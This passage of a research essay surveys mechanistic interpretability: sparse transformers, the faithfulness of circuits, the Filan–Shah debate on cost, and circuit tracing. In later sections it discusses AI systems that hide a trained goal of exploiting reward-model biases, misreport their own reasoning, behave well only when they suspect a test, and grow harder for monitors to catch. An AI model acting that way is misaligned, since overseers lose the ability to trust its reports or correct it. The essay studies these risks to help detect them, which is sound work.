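Limiting a different simple quantity, the number of nonzero weights, has produced much more readable networks. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

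Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model uses one neuron that detects either kind of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections in all, including those outside the circuit,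 so a reader could plausibly find the circuit by inspecting the weights.

A circuit for counting brackets provides better evidence that the researchers understood part of how the model works. The model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar capability. This is the kind of result Filan wanted, because reading the algorithm revealed a fault and showed which inputs would trigger it.

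The team examined only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also did other things.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of equal ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste that capacity. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they thought such models were unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Understanding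 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports the same limit on scale.

### Small circuits can mislead

The circuits may also be less faithful to the model than they look. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on three English-language tasks and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly for two tasks and less so for the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model does not do if it has enough parts to choose from.

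Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori kept the 77 runs that performed well on these sentences, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. These circuits misdescribe the model even though they do well on the sentences used to find them, which is roughly what Goh's definition requires.

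Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori's version also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. But they showed that disabling a circuit badly damages the model's performance on the task, so the nodes they found matter.

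Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'", which they then tested on new text. Rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in a sparse model Drori trained. The figures were 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

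Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable description. Some may have roles too complex for the method's simple rules. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so it falls short of pseudocode.

Limiting the number of active neurons instead of weights may be more efficient. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at once. A language model described each of 100 neurons from examples, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 test sentences, 50 or fewer neurons recovered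 at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its next word, and the median was 12 neurons.

The sparse model's processing blocks were eight times as wide as the dense model's. This is a much smaller overhead than Gao and colleagues report, though width only roughly indicates how much compute a model needs. However, each circuit explains only one prediction, and nobody has shown that the method works on larger models.

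These experiments partly support Filan's reply to Wei Dai, since a simple quantity can make a network considerably easier to read without anyone judging readability during training. They also support Wei Dai's warning that pursuing both readability and capability is much harder than pursuing capability alone. When leogao (2025) announced the OpenAI results on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a system's high-level goals, which would presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Wei Dai's main claim was about human-level systems, and no sparse model is close to that level. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

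## Is reading the network affordable, and is it the right check?

Rohin Shah, then a fellow doctoral student at Berkeley, welcomed Filan's 2018 post in his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter. He said he would be really excited to see good work on the agenda, and that it would be a big step forward in how people design neural networks. In a 2020 exchange under "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment", he still wanted more people to do the research. But he doubted that it would prevent a catastrophe in the way Filan described, in which developers would read a system, see that it was dangerous and decide not to deploy it. He thought mechanistic transparency would take too many resources, and that several other routes to safety were more plausible.

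### The cost of understanding one classifier

Shah first guessed that even if Filan's research on modularity worked perfectly, a system that developers understood mechanistically would cost 100 times as much as one they did not. Filan agreed that this was probably somewhat too expensive. But he suspected that Shah had based the figure on OpenAI's work on image recognition. If so, he thought it was too high, because later researchers would already know a good deal about what to look for. Shah replied that he had made the number up, and that an estimate based on the OpenAI work would be far higher.

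Filan estimated that training a classifier on ImageNet cost about $50. Researchers had probably spent around ten person-years understanding one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

Shah then looked for reasons the ratio might be too high. The $50 leaves out the salaries of the people who train the network, but he expected computing to cost more than staff before long, so including salaries would lower the ratio by a factor of two at most. It also leaves out the trial runs that developers use to choose settings, for which he allowed another factor of two. Data collection was harder to price, and he tentatively suggested a factor of ten. Together these bring the ratio down to 50,000 / (2 × 2 × 10) = 1,250, which is still more than twelve times the figure both men had considered too expensive.

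The comparison is not quite fair to Filan. Much of the ten person-years went into inventing methods, which nobody has to do twice, while training a classifier was already routine. Almost any human effort also looks expensive next to $50, whereas the same $2.5 million would add only 2.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run. But the work had not produced full understanding. Shah said only that Olah's group was "maybe getting close to a mechanistic-ish understanding" of its one network.

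Filan said he would not be very excited about transparency if every approach to it turned out to be prohibitively expensive.

### How the cost grows

Shah expected the work of understanding a network to grow, at best, in proportion to the network's complexity, if the network divides into neat modules. He thought faster growth was more likely, because he did not expect people to easily identify interpretable modules even where they exist.

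Filan pointed out that the computation needed for training also grows faster than the network does. He used two results from a paper on scaling laws for language models. The model's prediction error falls as C^−0.05 when computation C is the only limit, and as N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N is the only limit. He set the two equal, which gives C = N^1.6. Filan warned that it was not at all obvious he could do this, but Shah found the estimate reasonable.

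On this estimate, a network with 1,000 times as many parameters costs about 63,000 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding a network grows linearly with the number of parameters, it rises 1,000-fold, which is a fall of about 63-fold relative to the cost of training. If it grows with the square of the number of parameters, it rises a million-fold, or about 16-fold relative to training. The ratio stays constant if the cost of understanding grows with an exponent of 1.6.

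Later research changes the exponent. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the best language model for a given budget by increasing the number of parameters and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Training cost is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the number of parameters. The table applies both exponents to a network 1,000 times larger than the original classifier, starting from the corrected ratio of 1,250.

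| Growth in training cost | Ratio if understanding grows linearly | Ratio if understanding grows quadratically |
|---|---|---|
| N^1.6 | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| N² | 1.25 | 1,250 |

The newer exponent helps Filan's case, but the total work can be impossibly large even when the ratio is good. If reading InceptionV1, the classifier, takes ten person-years, reading a network a thousand times larger would take 10,000 person-years under linear growth and ten million under quadratic growth. InceptionV1 has roughly seven million parameters, so the larger network would have about seven billion, which is small for a current language model. Linear growth also assumes that the network divides into neat modules, which Filan's own clusterability experiments mostly failed to find in large networks.

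AI systems could do much of the reading instead of people, which would completely change these estimates. But under Filan's rule against relying on unverified systems, a person or a simpler trusted algorithm would still have to read the first of these AI systems.

### Systems that outperform people

Some of Shah's objections do not depend on how much work it takes to read a network. Researchers already have names for most of what an image classifier detects, but a system that is better than people at its task may use concepts that nobody has. His example was AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised professional players. He expected the problem to arise early in fields such as protein folding, where people have little intuition for the data.

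Filan thought the extra work was unavoidable, though he noted that people could reuse any new concept they learned. He thought specialists could start from inputs they understand and work forward one module at a time. He also expected planning to involve crisper, more mathematical algorithms than image recognition does.

In a later review of evhub's essay on Olah's views, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the networks that play it. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned from their moves and from the winning chances they assign to positions. But people did not even know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go with a satisfactory theory. Filan could not tell whether this was only for lack of trying. The example fits the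 doubt he expressed in the same review that inspecting neurons by hand would scale.

Shah also worried about what a summary leaves out. Programmers presumably understand the code they write, he said, and it still has bugs. With many layers of summary, developers could miss the detail that makes an AI system dangerous. Filan proposed that developers retrain each module to fit their description of it more closely. He hoped the remaining errors would be unrelated to one another, so that they would make the system perform worse without causing a disaster. Shah answered that if the description ran fast enough, developers could use it in place of the module. He guessed this would not work very well, because good descriptions that leave out nothing important probably do not exist.

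### The laptop that fell out of the sky

To show how hard mechanistic transparency is, Shah said he did not understand his laptop at that level, even though he had years of training in computer science and people had designed the laptop to be understood. Filan replied that only a system's developers need to understand it, and that no single developer has to understand all of it, as long as someone understands each intermediate part and someone understands how the parts combine. Laptop makers meet that standard, and Shah withdrew the example.

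Another commenter thought the laptop example supported Filan's side, because engineers came to understand laptops by developing them gradually over many years, and AI developers could do the same with networks. Shah then noticed that they had been discussing two different proposals. The commenter imagined developers who train small modules, understand each one, and use them to build larger ones. Shah had understood Filan to mean that developers train the whole network at once, with a penalty that encourages modularity, and then decode the result. He compared this to studying a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had built one.

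Filan's writing mostly supports Shah's reading. The 2020 post recommends regularising for transparency during training, and Filan had already told Wei Dai that he doubted the plan of building from separate modules. Shah thought the commenter's version could produce real understanding, but he also thought developers who built one module at a time would fall behind competitors who trained everything together.

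In a compromise also suggested in the thread, developers would train a moderately capable network as a whole, work out what its modules do, and reuse them when training a more capable one. This would spread the work of understanding over several generations of systems. It depends on whether modules can be moved from one network to another, which Filan had described in 2018 as an ideal for his primitives.

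### Preventing deception instead of detecting it

Shah listed six other ways to avoid a catastrophe and considered each more plausible than Filan's account. They were laws against building powerful AI, greater caution among researchers, systems with nothing to gain from a catastrophe, systems that avoid drastic actions, benchmarks for known problems, and training methods that produce aligned systems.

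Shah nevertheless thought Filan's research would help with four of the six. For example, researchers could train a deceptive system too weak to do harm and show the deception in its workings. This would persuade more people than strange behaviour alone, which might be a bug. They could also train small models in a test environment and check whether they had learned a forbidden kind of reasoning, which would be practical because the models are small. Filan accepted both examples. He was less convinced by Shah's idea that a law could require transparency for systems above a certain size, since the law would have little appeal if transparency barely worked.

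Shah also quoted Evan Hubinger's argument that if you have to decide whether an arbitrary model is deceptive, you have "already lost". Hubinger wanted developers to design training to steer away from deceptive models.

Filan replies that developers need transparency for this too. In adversarial training, a second system searches for situations in which the first behaves badly, and it needs a good deal of information about how the first system works to find them. In debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other, each debater must be able to detect when the other is being deceitful. Filan cites an essay by Hubinger himself for a similar conclusion.

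In the four-neuron network, for instance, an adversary that can read the weights can use them to choose test values of *a* above 1000. So Hubinger's objection is strong against checking a network only after training, but much weaker against reading networks in general. Reading during training might also take less work, since an adversary needs to understand the network only well enough to find a bad case.

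### Explaining one decision at a time

Another commenter on the 2020 post asked whether developers would do better to explain particular decisions. A human chess player who moves the queen into enemy territory might explain that there was no checkmate in sight and that the aim was to be more aggressive and bring the bishop in next. A program that searches through possible moves might instead report that it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. The program's algorithm is completely transparent, but the player's answer seems more helpful to someone looking for mistakes.

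Filan thought that each answer reveals a different kind of mistake. A coach could use the player's answer to correct their chess. The program's answer shows that the program doesn't look far enough ahead, which is a fault in its reasoning. That answer also applies to every position and is less likely to have been made up afterwards.

The commenter cared most about deception and thought an unusual input would be its most likely cause, so a tool that explains the system's response to that input could catch it. In the four-neuron network, explaining the answer for *a* = 1500 would immediately expose the fourth neuron, but explaining the answers for any number of inputs below 1000 would not. Filan wanted assurance about situations that developers cannot simulate and have not yet seen. Explaining single decisions suits a monitor that runs while the system is in use, provided it works fast enough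 to stop a harmful action.

### Circuit tracing

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to read a commercial language model, explains single responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Haiku's neurons are mostly polysemantic, so the team trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can name.

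For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of the active features and their effects on one another, remove the parts that contribute little, and group related features by hand. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or add features in that model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one prompt, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

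They also found signs of planning, which bears on Filan's expectation that planning would be comparatively easy to read. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have failed to detect it.

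Reading the internals also showed that the model's own explanations could be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, but when asked, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Filan had raised the risk of invented explanations in his answer about chess.

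But circuit tracing falls well short of what Filan asked for. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. The method also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Filan's definition of faithful requires that expanding every step lead back to the original network, and here it does not. Shah's guess about descriptions that leave things out seems right in this case, since even 30 million features do not reproduce the model exactly.

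The work is also slow. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 10,000 such prompts would take one person about 15 working years, and if the success rate held, three quarters of the resulting graphs would be unsatisfying. Anthropic suggests that AI assistance may be necessary for longer texts, which again raises the question of who would check the assistant.

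### Full understanding or useful tools

Some leading researchers have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but now saw it as one useful tool among many. He described this as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Shah held a similar position in 2020, when he valued the research because it would help other safety methods.

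Others still argue for much deeper understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that working out what models are thinking and how they operate seemed of overriding importance. He pointed out that most people had believed for decades that this was impossible. OpenAI researchers, in work on weight-sparse transformers published later that year, also pursued the older aim of understanding circuits completely, though only in small models.

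A partial reading can already be useful. In his review, Filan asked about progress in an "auditing game", a way of testing whether interpretability helps people find problems in a model. Anthropic has since reported an experiment of this kind on a version of Claude trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but Anthropic's researchers found features for it inside the network without needing pseudocode for the whole model. Because the model was deliberately given this goal, the experiment does not show how often the method would miss one that arose by accident.

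### Models that recognise a test

Shah listed benchmarks among the alternatives, and developers rely heavily on behavioural tests. The results are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 95% of 1,000 tests, only the other 50 can reveal the misbehavior, and the chance that it behaves well in all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it never suspected a test, the chance of good behavior in all 1,000 would be about two in a billion. A real model that suspects a test may behave no differently, however.

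The suspicion of being tested could act as a trigger, like the factors of RSA-2048 in Filan's 2020 example. It is a much more ordinary trigger, which strengthens his case for looking inside the network. Developers can also have another AI system monitor a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works, but this safeguard is becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

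None of this makes full mechanistic transparency less work, but it does suggest a narrower job for interpretability, finding whatever inside a model distinguishes a test from real use and which of its decisions depend on that. Developers could then alter that part of the network and repeat the test, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. They would still have to show that they had found every way the model detects a test, and current tools leave most of the computation unexplained.
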